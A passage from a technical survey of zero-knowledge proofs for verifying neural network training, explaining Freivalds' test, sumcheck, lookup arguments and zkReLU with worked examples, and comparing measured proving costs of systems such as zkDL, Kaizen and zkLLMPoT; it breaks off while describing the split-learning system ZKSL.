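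Lu and colleagues propose that when a stage raises an alarm, a trusted central server should skip that stage and the one before it for the rest of the pass. They tested this with corrupted activations in half of the training steps. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 19.1 on paper abstracts, compared with 35.3 after honest training, although they suspect that skipping layers helped mainly by reducing the overfitting seen in the honest model. In a system with proofs, the declared rule would have to allow for skipped stages, because the next stage's input would no longer be its predecessor's output.

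Finally, each neighbour still sees unencrypted activations and can infer private values from them. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem to other defences. In the two-weight model, suppose Ana is honest and uses the same input x at both steps. Ben receives 6, returns a gradient of 1, and then receives 5.6. From the update rule, he knows that her weight changed by −0.1x and her activation by −0.1x². The activation fell by 0.4, so x² = 4, and her input and initial weight must be either 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. Ana's valid proofs make Ben more confident in this conclusion because they show that she followed the rule.

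Random noise in the activations would make such inferences less certain, but Lu and colleagues warn that strong noise makes training much less efficient. The forward relation would also have to include the noise and require it to come from an agreed seed, because otherwise a participant could pass off any false activation as a noisy one.

Participants could instead compute on encrypted values, or split each value into random-looking shares and compute on the shares together. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of encrypted computation as very high and that of shared computation as high. They also note that encryption alone provides no verification and shared computation only a limited form, so participants would still need proofs, adapted to values that no single participant can see.

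## Proof techniques for the arithmetic of a layer

Most of the computation in a fully connected layer is matrix multiplication. Sun and colleagues train a network with layers of 1,024 neurons on batches of 64 examples, so one forward product Z = AW takes 64 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 67 million, multiplications. Proving them one at a time would take a great deal of computation. Provers can avoid this because checking a matrix product is much easier than computing it. The rest of the layer, such as ReLU and rounding, involves far fewer operations, but each is harder to prove.

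### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check a claimed matrix product C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector x and checks whether A(Bx) equals Cx. This takes three matrix-vector products instead of one matrix-matrix product.

| Matrix | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| True product AB | 4, 4 | 10, 8 |
| False product | 4, 4 | 10, 9 |

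With the test vector x = (1, 5), Bx is (2, 11) and A(Bx) is (24, 50). The true product also gives (24, 50), but the false product gives (24, 55), so the verifier rejects it.

A false product passes only if its errors cancel out. Here, with the test vector (1, r), the false result differs from the true one by r, so the false product passes only if r = 0. If the verifier picks r at random from a field of size p, the probability of this is 1/p. The same bound holds for matrices of any size if every entry of the test vector x is random. To pick only one random number, the verifier can instead use the powers 1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹ as the entries. This raises the bound to (n − 1)/p, because a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1 has at most n − 1 roots.

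For the layer of Sun and colleagues, the test takes about 1.2 million multiplications, 57 times fewer than computing the product. The reduction factor is roughly the batch size, so the test saves nothing on a single example. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a protocol for running a model split between two parties, avoids this limitation by preparing part of the check in advance. The verifier multiplies the weights by k secret random vectors once, and each later check needs only a few short vector products. A false output passes with probability at most 1/pᵏ in one layer and L/pᵏ over L layers. In training, the weights change at every step, so the verifier would have to repeat the preparation each time.

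Freivalds' test also requires the verifier to hold all three matrices. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, Ben has neither Ana's input nor her weight, so he could not run it. He needs a test in which the prover computes with the matrices and the verifier sees only a few numbers.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan proves that a long sum has a claimed value. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and the layer above has 65,536 output entries. To avoid proving each entry separately, the prover turns the matrices into polynomials and uses sumcheck to prove the product at one random point.

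The polynomial for a matrix is its multilinear extension. If we number the rows and columns of A as 0 and 1, its extension is

Ã(x, y) = 1(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 3x(1 − y) + 4xy = 1 + 2x + y.

Ã(0, 1) is 2, the entry in row 0 and column 1. We can also evaluate the polynomial at points where the matrix has no entry. For example, Ã(4, 3) = 12. "Multilinear" means that no variable has an exponent above 1, and only one such polynomial fits each matrix. The polynomial for B is B̃(x, y) = 2 − x − 2y + 3xy, and the one for the true product is C̃(x, y) = 4 + 6x − 2xy.

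For larger matrices, we write the row and column numbers in binary and use one variable for each bit. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, gives the general formula for a table M with 2ⁿ entries:

M̃(r) = Σ_b M(b) · Πⱼ (rⱼbⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − bⱼ))

Here b runs over all strings of n bits. If a dimension is not a power of two, the prover pads it with zeros, as in *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving fine-tuning. For example, the prover would pad a layer with 3,072 inputs to 4,096.

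If two matrices differ in even one entry, their extensions agree at a random point with probability at most n/p. The extensions also obey the rule for matrix multiplication at every point:

C̃(x, y) = Σₖ Ã(x, k) B̃(k, y)

The sum still runs only over the real columns of A, here k = 0 and k = 1. Suppose the prover has committed to A, B and the claimed product. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say (4, 2). The prover opens its commitment to the product there and gets C̃(4, 2) = 12. It now has to show that Ã(4, 0)B̃(0, 2) + Ã(4, 1)B̃(1, 2) = 12.
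2. The prover replaces k with a variable t and sends the polynomial g(t) = Ã(4, t)B̃(t, 2) = (9 + t)(5t − 2) = 5t² + 43t − 18.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −18 + 30 = 12.
4. The verifier picks a random value for t, say 3, and computes g(3) = 156.
5. The prover opens its commitments to A and B, which give Ã(4, 3) = 12 and B̃(3, 2) = 13. The verifier checks that 12 × 13 = 156.

If the prover had committed to the false product, the opening in step 1 would have given 20. The correct g would then fail step 3, so the prover would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5t² + 51t − 18, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 20. At t = 3 this polynomial gives 180, but the commitments to A and B still give 156. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at at most two points, so a false polynomial passes the check at a random t with probability at most 2/p.

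With larger matrices, k has several bits, and each bit takes one round. In each round, the prover sends a quadratic polynomial in the current bit, summed over all values of the later bits. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous polynomial's value at the last random number, then picks a new random number. Sun and colleagues' layer needs ten rounds, in which the prover sends 30 numbers. *VeriLoRA* also runs rounds for the row and column bits of the product, which would bring the total to 26 rounds.

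The ten-round version accepts a false product with probability at most 36/p. The rounds contribute 20/p, and the choice of point contributes 16/p because the product has 6 row bits and 10 column bits. With a prime p of about 250 bits, this probability is negligible. The Fiat–Shamir method turns the exchange into a single message.

### The cost of a sumcheck

The prover first computes the product by any method. It then uses the random point to combine the rows of A into a single row and the columns of W into a single column. *Sable* reports that the sumcheck for an m × k matrix times a k × n matrix takes on the order of mk + kn operations. For the layer above, that is about 1.1 million operations, less than 2% of the 67 million in the product itself. The rounds add very little work because the prover can merge pairs of entries after each one, which halves the tables.

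This comparison makes the prover look better than it is, because the prover's operations are much slower than those of ordinary training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two 256-bit field elements takes many smaller integer operations, and until very recently provers could not use the parts of a graphics processor that make training fast.

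Commitments often take the prover more work than the sumcheck. Thaler writes in *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025) that two tasks dominate a prover's work: committing to data and proving that the committed data are well-formed. Sun and colleagues use Hyrax, a commitment scheme in which the prover's work grows in proportion to D, the number of committed values. The commitment's size and the verifier's work grow only with √D, and an opening proof grows with log D. For a layer with 2^20 (about a million) weights, √D is 1,024.

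Liang and colleagues prove an evaluation of a finished model, so they can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. Training changes the weights at every step, so each layer needs a new commitment each time.

The basic protocol is not zero-knowledge (ZKProof, 2020). In the example, the verifier learned that Ã(4, 3) = 12, an equation in the private entries of A. The prover's polynomials also reveal partial sums, a problem that *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) aims to solve. To hide these sums, the prover commonly commits to a random polynomial beforehand and runs the protocol on a random combination of it and the real one. The prover must also hide the final values of Ã and B̃ in commitments and prove that their product is correct. According to Sun and colleagues, zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck add negligible overhead for large inputs.

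### One product in inference, three in training

Inference takes one matrix product per fully connected layer, Z = AW. Training adds two more, G_Z Wᵀ for the gradient with respect to A and AᵀG_Z for the gradient with respect to W. In the layer described above, each of the three products takes 67 million multiplications. A network of L such layers needs L products for inference and 3L − 1 for a training step, because the first layer doesn't need a gradient with respect to its input data. With eight layers, that is 8 products for inference and 23 for a training step.

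The products in a language model's attention mechanism, which multiplies activations by other activations, follow the same pattern. Each forward product has two inputs, and computing the gradient for each input takes one more product.

The transposed matrices need no separate commitments, since the extension of Wᵀ at (x, y) is the extension of W at (y, x). A, W and G_Z each appear in two of the three products, so the sumchecks end with claims about each matrix at two different points. The prover can open each commitment twice, or combine the claims with random weights and use another sumcheck to reduce them to one point. Sun and colleagues combine claims this way when they prove many layers together.

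The weight update is much easier to prove than the matrix products, because the verifier only has to compare both sides of the equation at one random point. But the learning rate is a fraction, so the prover has to round after multiplying by it, and a finite field has no operation for rounding.

### Operations that a finite field lacks

Field division can't be used to bring a product back to its original scale. In ordinary arithmetic, 7 divided by 2 is 3.5, which a computer can round to 3 or 4, but modulo 101 it is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108 = 101 + 7. The field also has no natural order, so no addition or multiplication can show that p − 3, which stands for −3, should be treated as negative.

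A single polynomial can't easily replace ReLU. A polynomial that matched ReLU on every whole number from −32,768 to 32,767 would be zero at 32,769 of them but not at the others, so its degree would have to be at least 32,769. Some earlier systems replaced ReLU with the square function or an approximate polynomial, so they proved the training of a different model.

A better approach is to treat these operations like division with a remainder. The prover adds the result to the witness and proves it is correct, usually by showing that a number lies in a certain range.

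**Bit decomposition.** Suppose a layer computes z = −3 and all values lie between −8 and 7. The prover commits to four bits and proves that

z = −8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀.

The bits of −3 are 1, 1, 0, 1, since −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The bit b₃ is 1 exactly when z is negative, so the output of ReLU is a = (1 − b₃)z, which is 0 for z = −3. The bits of 5 are 0, 1, 0, 1, so the output for z = 5 is 5.

The prover must also show that every bit is 0 or 1, by proving b(b − 1) = 0. Without this check, it could set b₀ to −3 and the other bits to 0, and pass off −3 as the output of ReLU. With the check and b₃ set to 0, the other three bits can only produce numbers from 0 to 7, so they can't produce −3. The drawback is a larger witness, since a 32-bit number requires 32 committed bits.

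The prover and verifier can instead use a **lookup argument**. They agree on a public table of all sixteen input-output pairs, from (−8, 0) to (7, 7), and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table without revealing which one.

Suppose a layer applies ReLU to −3, 5 and −3. After the prover commits to the inputs and outputs, the verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both parties turn every pair (z, a) into the single number z + 10a. The pairs used become −3, 55 and −3. The prover commits to how often it used each row of the table: twice for −3, once for 55, and never for the rest. It then proves that

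Σᵢ 1/(X − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

at a random X, where fᵢ are the numbers used, tⱼ the numbers in the table and mⱼ the counts. Here both sides are 2/(X + 3) + 1/(X − 55). If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −3 into 3, the left side would contain 1/(X − 27). No row of the table is 27, so no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of X.

Xia and colleagues note that the work required grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for all 32-bit numbers would have over four billion rows, so a prover would split each number into two 16-bit pieces and look them up in a table of 65,536 rows. The same method works for exponentials, because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ.

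Softmax and normalisation combine several of these operations. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Normalisation keeps activations at a similar size, often by dividing them by their root mean square. Liang and colleagues use lookups and simple equations to prove both.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) avoids computing the square root in the field. For the activations 3, 5, 2 and 7, the squares sum to 87. The prover supplies the quotient 21 and the remainder 3, and the verifier can check that 87 = 21 × 4 + 3 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 4. Wang adds 1 to the quotient to prevent division by zero, so the prover needs the whole-number part of the square root of 22. It supplies 4 and proves that 4² ≤ 22 < 5². Range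 checks enforce these inequalities and the limits on the remainder. Rounding the exact root mean square of 4.66 to 4 is crude, but a larger scale would make the relative error small.

The systems of Wang and of Liang and colleagues prove only the forward pass, but a proof of training must also cover the derivatives. The softmax derivative is fairly easy to prove. If the outputs are pᵢ and the incoming gradients are gᵢ, the gradient for each score is pᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ), which requires only additions, multiplications and rescaling. For a smooth activation function such as GELU, the prover would need another table for the derivative.

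### ReLU and its derivative in one proof

ReLU and its derivative both depend on the sign of the input, so a prover that has proved the sign for the forward pass can reuse it in the backward pass. The zkReLU protocol of Sun and colleagues does this and includes the rescaling in the same proof.

With a scale of 2ᴿ, rescaling means dividing each product by 2ᴿ. If Z is the output of a matrix product and G_A the gradient that arrives from the next layer, zkReLU proves these four equations for each neuron and example:

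Z = 2ᴿZ′ + remainder  
A = (1 − B)Z′  
G_A = 2ᴿG_A′ + remainder  
G_Z = (1 − B)G_A′

B is the sign bit of Z, and it appears in both the second and fourth equations. Take a scale of 4 and two neurons whose matrix products are −13 and 21:

| Quantity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, Z | −13 | 21 |
| Rescaled, Z′ | −3 | 5 |
| Sign bit, B | 1 | 0 |
| Activation, A | 0 | 5 |
| Incoming gradient, G_A | 11 | −9 |
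| Rescaled, G_A′ | 3 | −2 |
| Outgoing gradient, G_Z | 0 | −2 |

To pass the gradient of 3 through neuron 1, a dishonest participant would have to set B to 0. But B is the first bit of Z, which is −13 for this neuron, so B must be 1.

The prover commits only to the bits of Z and G_A, because the other values can be computed from them. For example, −13 in six bits is 110011. Dropping the last two bits leaves 1100, which represents −4. Adding the higher of the two dropped bits gives −3, which is −13/4 rounded to the nearest whole number. One combined proof shows that all the bits in the layer are 0 or 1 and that they produce the right values of Z, A, G_A and G_Z.

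Sun and colleagues use a scale of 2¹⁶ and 32-bit values after rescaling, so each entry of Z and G_A takes 48 bits, or 96 bits per activation. A layer with 1,024 neurons and a batch of 64 then has about 6.3 million bits, six times the number of its weights. Splitting each value into 16-bit pieces and looking them up in a table would replace the 96 bits with six pieces, though the prover would also have to do extra work to handle the table and extract the sign.

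These committed bits also reconnect the layers, which ReLU separates. Without ReLU, each layer's sumcheck would end with a claim about the previous layer's output, and the prover could start the next sumcheck from that claim without a commitment. Sun and colleagues use the separation between layers to prove many layers and training steps together.

zkReLU computes ReLU exactly, but many current language models do not use ReLU. Of the four model families that Liang and colleagues study, only OPT does. Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder use SwiGLU, a smooth function whose derivative depends on more than a sign.

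### Circuit-based and sumcheck-based systems

Unlike the layer-specific sumchecks above, Groth16 and PLONK work for any computation. The prover writes the whole computation as a circuit, and the proof system turns the circuit's equations into a few polynomial identities. However, a naive circuit for the layer of Sun and colleagues would contain all 67 million multiplications.

A random test can shrink the circuit too. Wang uses a method from an earlier system, zkVC, that combines all entries of a product with powers of a random number z. For the small matrices above and z = 5, the true product gives

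4 + 4 × 5 + 10 × 25 + 8 × 125 = 1,274.

The prover can get the same number from A and B with only two multiplications of private values, instead of the eight in the ordinary product:

(1 + 3 × 25)(2 + 0 × 5) + (2 + 4 × 25)(1 + 2 × 5) = 152 + 1,122 = 1,274.

For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, this reduces the number of equations in Wang's PLONK-type system from the order of abn to an + nb, or from 67 million to 1.1 million for the layer above. The prover must fix the matrices before it learns z, as with any random challenge.

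After this change, the count is about the same as for sumcheck. But Groth16 and PLONK also need cryptographic work for the values in the circuit and, in their original forms, a transform similar to the fast Fourier transform. Sumcheck itself needs only field arithmetic, and the prover uses commitments only when it has to fix or open a matrix. The table compares the systems for a circuit with N gates and a committed matrix with D entries.

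| | Groth16 | PLONK (original) | Sumcheck with Hyrax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | A new one for each circuit | One for all circuits up to a maximum size | None |
| Proof size | Constant | Constant | Grows with log D, plus √D for commitments |
| Prover time | About N log N | About N log N | Proportional to the size of the matrices |
| Verifier time | Constant, plus reading the public input | Constant, plus reading the public input | About √D |

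These differences come partly from the commitment scheme, which Xia and colleagues stress can be chosen largely independently of the rest of the system. Using sumcheck with a different scheme can make proofs smaller but require a trusted setup, while Kimchi, the version of PLONK that Wang uses, needs none. A later variant of PLONK replaces the Fourier-type transform with sumcheck.

A trusted setup is awkward for participants who do not trust each other. With Groth16, they would need one for every kind of layer and another whenever they changed a layer's size, but not at each training step, because the weights are part of the witness and the circuit stays the same.

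Proof size matters less in split training. ZKProof notes that very short proofs are important when a blockchain has to store them forever, but in split training a participant already sends its neighbour 65,536 activations for the layer above. The 30 numbers of a sumcheck add almost nothing to that, and even the commitments are small by comparison.

Sumcheck has the advantage in prover time, which is the main obstacle. Peng and colleagues add that it suits neural networks because they are made of layers, and according to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models use it. But Sun and colleagues found that checking a proof often took about as long as producing it, because the verifier's steps mostly have to run one after another and cannot make full use of a graphics processor.

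Circuit-based systems are useful for combining proofs. Wang divides large matrices into small pieces, proves each piece separately, and then repeatedly proves that those proofs are valid until one short proof covers the whole model. Merging requires only the proofs and their public statements, so one participant in a split model could merge everyone's proofs without seeing their weights or data. Merging would, however, add to the total proving time.

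## Measured proving costs when one party trains the whole model

In the best-known experiments on proofs of training, one prover holds the data and every layer. This is simpler than splitting the model among several parties because the prover can organise the work as it likes and doesn't have to agree on a commitment with a party holding an adjacent layer. The results show the resources the techniques need before the model is divided.

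### From logistic regression to a deep network

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) built the first practical proofs of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. Their system covers only logistic regression, a single-layer model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. It uses a method called MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates a computation shared between several imaginary parties, commits to what each of them saw, and then opens a random selection of these records so that the verifier can look for contradictions.

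Liang and colleagues report that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, this system takes 10 minutes to make a proof and 30 seconds to check it. The proof is 350 MB. They list a further 3,690 seconds as commitment time, but committing to 1,000 weights should take a fraction of a second, so most of that time is probably other preparation.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also proves that training satisfied differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example and requires random noise in the updates. Liang and colleagues quote a proving time of 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights. The proof is interactive, so the verifier has to stay online throughout.

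In 2023, Sun and colleagues introduced zkDL, which proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates of a deep network. They tested it on a perceptron (a network made only of fully connected layers) with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10.5 million weights, which classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The experiments do not include convolutions, attention or normalisation. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, proving one training step on a batch of 64 examples took 49 seconds when the prover handled the layers one at a time. The prover reaches the abstract's figure of less than a second only by proving many layers and steps together.

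### How zkDL combines layers and steps

Training repeats the same few operations. At every step, each hidden layer after the first multiplies a 64 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. zkDL stacks all the matrices of one kind and treats each matrix's position in the stack as one more variable in the polynomials. A single sumcheck can then cover the whole stack because the prover has already committed to the values before and after every ReLU.

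The two-weight model shows how this works. To keep to whole numbers, let the second weight be 5 instead of 0.5, so that the layers compute 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 6 = 30. If n is 0 for the first layer and 1 for the second, the stacked weights, inputs and outputs have these extensions:

W̃(n) = 3 + 2n  
Ã(n) = 2 + 4n  
Z̃(n) = 6 + 24n

1. The verifier picks a random n, say 3. The prover opens its commitment to the outputs there and gets Z̃(3) = 78.
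2. The multilinear formula gives the first layer a weight of 1 − 3 = −2 and the second a weight of 3. The prover therefore has to show that −2 × (3 × 2) + 3 × (5 × 6) = 78.
3. It replaces the layer number with t and sends g(t) = (5t − 2)(3 + 2t)(2 + 4t). The factor 5t − 2 equals −2 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1.
4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −12 + 90 = 78, picks a random t, say 2, and computes g(2) = 560.
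5. The prover opens its commitments to the weights and inputs, which give W̃(2) = 7 and Ã(2) = 10. The verifier checks that 8 × 7 × 10 = 560.

The two products are now one, 7 × 10. With matrices, the last claim is about a single matrix product, which the prover handles with an ordinary sumcheck. Combining N products adds about log₂ N rounds, while proving them separately would take N sumchecks.

Combining speeds up proving by giving the graphics processor one large job instead of many small ones that each leave it partly idle. Sun and colleagues point out that it does not reduce the amount of computation proving requires in theory. Combining the layers within a step cut the proving time from 49 to 6.2 seconds. Combining 4 steps as well cut it to 1.9 seconds per step, and combining 16 cut it to 0.84 seconds. Beyond 16 steps, the time stopped falling because the stacked data no longer fitted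 in the processor's memory.

All these times are averages over a group of steps. A prover that had to finish each step's proof before starting the next would need 6.2 seconds per step.

The commitment size per step kept falling after the proving time levelled off. A Hyrax commitment grows with the square root of the data, so committing to 1,024 steps together takes only about 32 times as much space as committing to one. This reduced the average from 270 kB per step to 8.7 kB. Proving all 1,024 steps took about 15 minutes. The verifier received about 9 MB and took a little over 3 minutes to verify the proof.

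Batch size made little difference to proving time. With 16 steps combined, a step took 0.83 seconds to prove for 16 examples and 0.84 for 64. The weights and their gradients, whose number does not depend on batch size, probably account for most of the work. If so, a larger batch would reduce the proving time per example, at least until the activations required more work than the weights.

By a rough estimate, the fastest proof would take 400 times as long as the training it covers. An ordinary training step takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and example, or 4 billion for this network and a batch of 64. An A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, the step would take about 2 milliseconds.

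### One proof for a run of any length

The verifier's work in zkDL still grows with the length of the run. At the rate above, 5,000 steps would take about 16 minutes to check and 100,000 steps more than five hours. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) remove this growth with a system called Kaizen. After each training step, the prover publishes a commitment to the new weights and one proof that covers every step so far. It does this by recursion, which means proving that an earlier proof is valid:

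1. After step 1, the prover shows that the new weights follow from the starting weights.
2. After step 2, it proves two things together: the newest weights follow from those of step 1, and the verification algorithm accepts the proof for step 1.
3. After every later step t, it proves that the weights follow from those of step t − 1 and that the verification algorithm accepts the previous proof.

A valid proof for step 1,000 shows that step 1,000 was correct and that the prover had a valid proof for step 999. The proof for step 999 shows the same for steps 999 and 998, and so on back to the start. The verifier therefore needs only the latest proof, and the prover does not have to fix the number of steps in advance.

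Recursion adds work for the prover, which must also write the verification algorithm as a circuit and prove it at every step. Checking that a commitment opens to a claimed value is a computationally heavy part of this circuit in most recursive systems. Kaizen uses sumcheck-based proofs for the training step and commitments that the prover can aggregate, merging claims about several committed polynomials into one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that these techniques make their prover 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs and reduce its memory overhead by a factor of 27.

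Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a convolutional image network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take more than ten days. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of earlier steps or the size of the dataset. A worker who joined a training run at step 4,000 could therefore verify the run's whole history in that time.

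zkDL proves about 1,024 training steps in the 15 minutes that Kaizen spends on one. Part of this difference comes from the networks. Kaizen's VGG-11 uses convolutions, which apply each weight at many positions in an image, so on 32 × 32 images it needs about 15 times as many multiplications per example as zkDL's perceptron. Kaizen's batch is a quarter the size of zkDL's, so each of its steps needs about four times as many multiplications. The rest of the thousandfold difference must come from the recursion and from differences in proof design, hardware and software.

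The latest version of the paper also measures tree-shaped recursion. The prover proves the steps separately, merges the proofs in pairs, and repeats the merging until one proof remains. For 1,024 steps, this takes ten levels of merging, whereas a chain would be 1,024 levels deep. Different machines can work on different branches in parallel. A shallow tree is also easier to justify in theory. Establishing knowledge soundness requires extracting the witness from the last proof, then from the proofs inside it, and so on. In general arguments of this kind, the extractor's work can multiply at every level.

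### Language models, without the training

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Their system, zkLLMPoT, covers only the audit described earlier, a forward pass of the finished model on texts that the auditor chooses, so the work needed for a proof does not depend on how long the training took. It proves neither pre-training nor fine-tuning, although its title includes "proof of training".

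An auditor can also compare the model with a committed earlier version. If the loss on medical texts has fallen, the proof shows that the new model is better at them. The proof guarantees cryptographically that the score is real, but it checks only final performance, not how the trainer achieved the improvement.

For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100, and verification took less than half a second on an ordinary processor. The proofs were 17 to 20 MiB. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving took 131 seconds, and committing to the weights would take about half an hour at the reported rate.

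These figures rest on several shortcuts. Liang and colleagues tested a single sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), using synthetic numbers in tables of the right dimensions instead of real weights and texts. They timed each kind of operation separately and added up the times, and for the comparison across model sizes they interpolated some of the costs. They also had the graphics processor to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active.

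zkLLMPoT certifies a much larger model in less time than the earlier systems in the paper's comparison take to prove one training step, because it proves much less. The paper presents zkLLMPoT as faster on this basis, but the comparison omits zkDL, which proves a complete training step for 10 million weights in under a second.

The measurements still help estimate how long a full proof of training would take at this size. Matrix products in the linear layers took only 4 to 6 seconds, while softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time. Commitment took longer than everything else combined. Training needs a new commitment at every step, so the commitment and the forward pass alone would take 191 to 248 seconds per step. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, so committing to its state as well would triple the commitment time to between 7 and 10 minutes.

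Better software could reduce the proving time. Per weight, the entire zkDL proof of a training step takes less time than zkLLMPoT's commitment alone (about 80 seconds per billion weights, against 124 to 142). Larger batches would increase the proving time. A pre-training batch for a model with a billion weights often contains about a million tokens, or 2,000 sequences like the one tested. If proving time grew in proportion, one graphics processor would need about a day to prove the forward pass of one training step.

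### The results side by side

For systems that combine several steps, the table gives averages per step. Sun and colleagues report proofs and commitments separately, and the data column includes both.

| Experiment | Model | Computation covered | Proving time | Data for the verifier | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | Whole training run | 10 min, plus 62 min listed as commitment | 350 MB | 30 s |
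| Sun and colleagues, one layer at a time | Perceptron, 10 million weights | One training step, batch of 64 | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
| The same, layers combined | Same | Same | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| The same, layers and 16 steps combined | Same | Same | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
| The same, layers and 1,024 steps combined | Same | Same | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | One training step, batch of 16 | 15 min | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 s for the whole run |
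| Liang and colleagues | Four language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One forward pass, 512 tokens | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitment | 17–20 MiB | 0.41–0.43 s |

The first row covers a whole training run of a tiny model, and the next five cover a single step each. The last row covers no training at all, so it doesn't show that language models are easier to prove than VGG-11. The times also differ in whether they include commitment. Those of Sun and colleagues cover their complete protocol, while Liang and colleagues list commitment separately. For Kaizen, they list 218 seconds for commitment and 882 for proving, but the abstract of the Kaizen paper gives only the proving time, as 15 minutes. Liang and colleagues write in one place that they ran the code of Garg and colleagues on their own server, and in another that all the earlier figures come from the original papers.

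The four zkDL rows make the most informative comparison because they use the same model, hardware and software and differ only in grouping. The total gain is a factor of 58.

### Could separate participants get the same saving?

In zkDL, one prover commits to all the layers. If Ana and Ben each keep a layer private, neither can build the combined stack. Each can still get most of the speedup by combining the training steps of their own layer.

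In the experiment, the stack fully used the graphics processor once it held 16 steps of eight or nine layers each, or roughly 130 to 140 layers. A participant with one such layer could fully use a processor by combining about 130 steps, and participants would work at the same time on separate machines. Larger models may not need to combine steps. The stack contains about 170 million weights, and a stage of a large language model can easily contain more, so a single step could probably keep the processor busy. The factor of 58 is partly due to testing small layers.

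Waiting for 130 steps is a problem when participants do not trust each other. If Ana cheats at step 1, Ben finds out after step 130, and everyone has to return to the weights from before step 1. Each participant also has to keep the weights from all 130 steps. Sun and colleagues give this storage as the reason not to combine all the steps of a run.

The participants mainly lose compactness by proving separately. With N equal layers, their separate Hyrax commitments take up about √N times as much space as a combined one, or 2.8 times for eight layers, and the verifier has to check N proofs. To recover this part of the saving, they would have to produce one proof together.

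In the example with weights 3 and 5, computing the polynomial g(t) requires the sum of 3 × 6 (Ana's weight times Ben's input) and 5 × 2 (Ben's weight times Ana's input). Ana can compute the first product herself because Ben's input is the activation she sent him. Neither can compute the second alone, because Ben's weight and Ana's input are both private. They would need a secure multiplication protocol, which lets two parties compute a product without showing each other the factors. With real matrices, they would have to do this for long vectors.

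The participants could avoid most of the secure multiplications by reordering the sumcheck rounds. zkDL starts with the rounds for the layer number, but the protocol works in any order. If the rounds for the positions inside the matrices come first, every product involves only one layer. Each participant computes a polynomial for their own layer, and the joint polynomial is a weighted sum of these. To hide the separate polynomials, the participants can add random numbers that cancel in the sum. After these rounds, each layer's matrix product is reduced to a product of two numbers. The participants can then multiply securely or prove the remaining small products separately.

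Opening the commitments requires only sums as well. With Pedersen commitments, the participants can add up their contributions to an opening without revealing them.

Joint proving would therefore require little secure computation but close coordination. All participants must commit before the first random challenge, use the same challenges throughout, and answer in every round, so the proof stops if one drops out. The layers must also have similar shapes because, as Sun and colleagues note, combining a large layer with small ones wastes work on padding. This makes joint proving a better fit for a language model with identical blocks than for a bank and an insurer with different networks. Liang and colleagues leave protocols for jointly held models to future work.

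A more serious weakness of a joint proof is that if it fails, the verifier knows that someone cheated but not who. A bad final score has the same problem. The participants would have to keep enough of their separate messages to trace the error, which would take up much of the space the joint proof saved.

Recursion gives a short proof without this weakness. Each participant proves their own stage, and whoever merges the proofs checks each one first and can identify who sent an invalid one. The proofs could be merged in a tree like Kaizen's, with branches for stages as well as steps. The participants would then have to do the extra computation for recursive proving, which zkDL avoids by leaving the verifier with more to check.

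## Measured proving costs in split training

In a split model, each participant has to prove its own layers without seeing anyone else's, while others wait for its results. Zheng and colleagues' system, ZKSL, comes closest to doing this in practice. Several parties hold parts of one network, and each proves its computations in every training round. With graphics processors, the parties that held the data spent 31 to 60 times as long proving as computing. The ratio would probably be much higher if proving time were compared with the time ordinary training software takes.

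### A training round in ZKSL

One party holds the labels, like the lender in the loan example, and the others hold the data. A round has four steps:

1. Each data holder commits to its batch and its weights and computes its embedding. It sends the label holder the embedding, both commitments and a proof of the forward pass.
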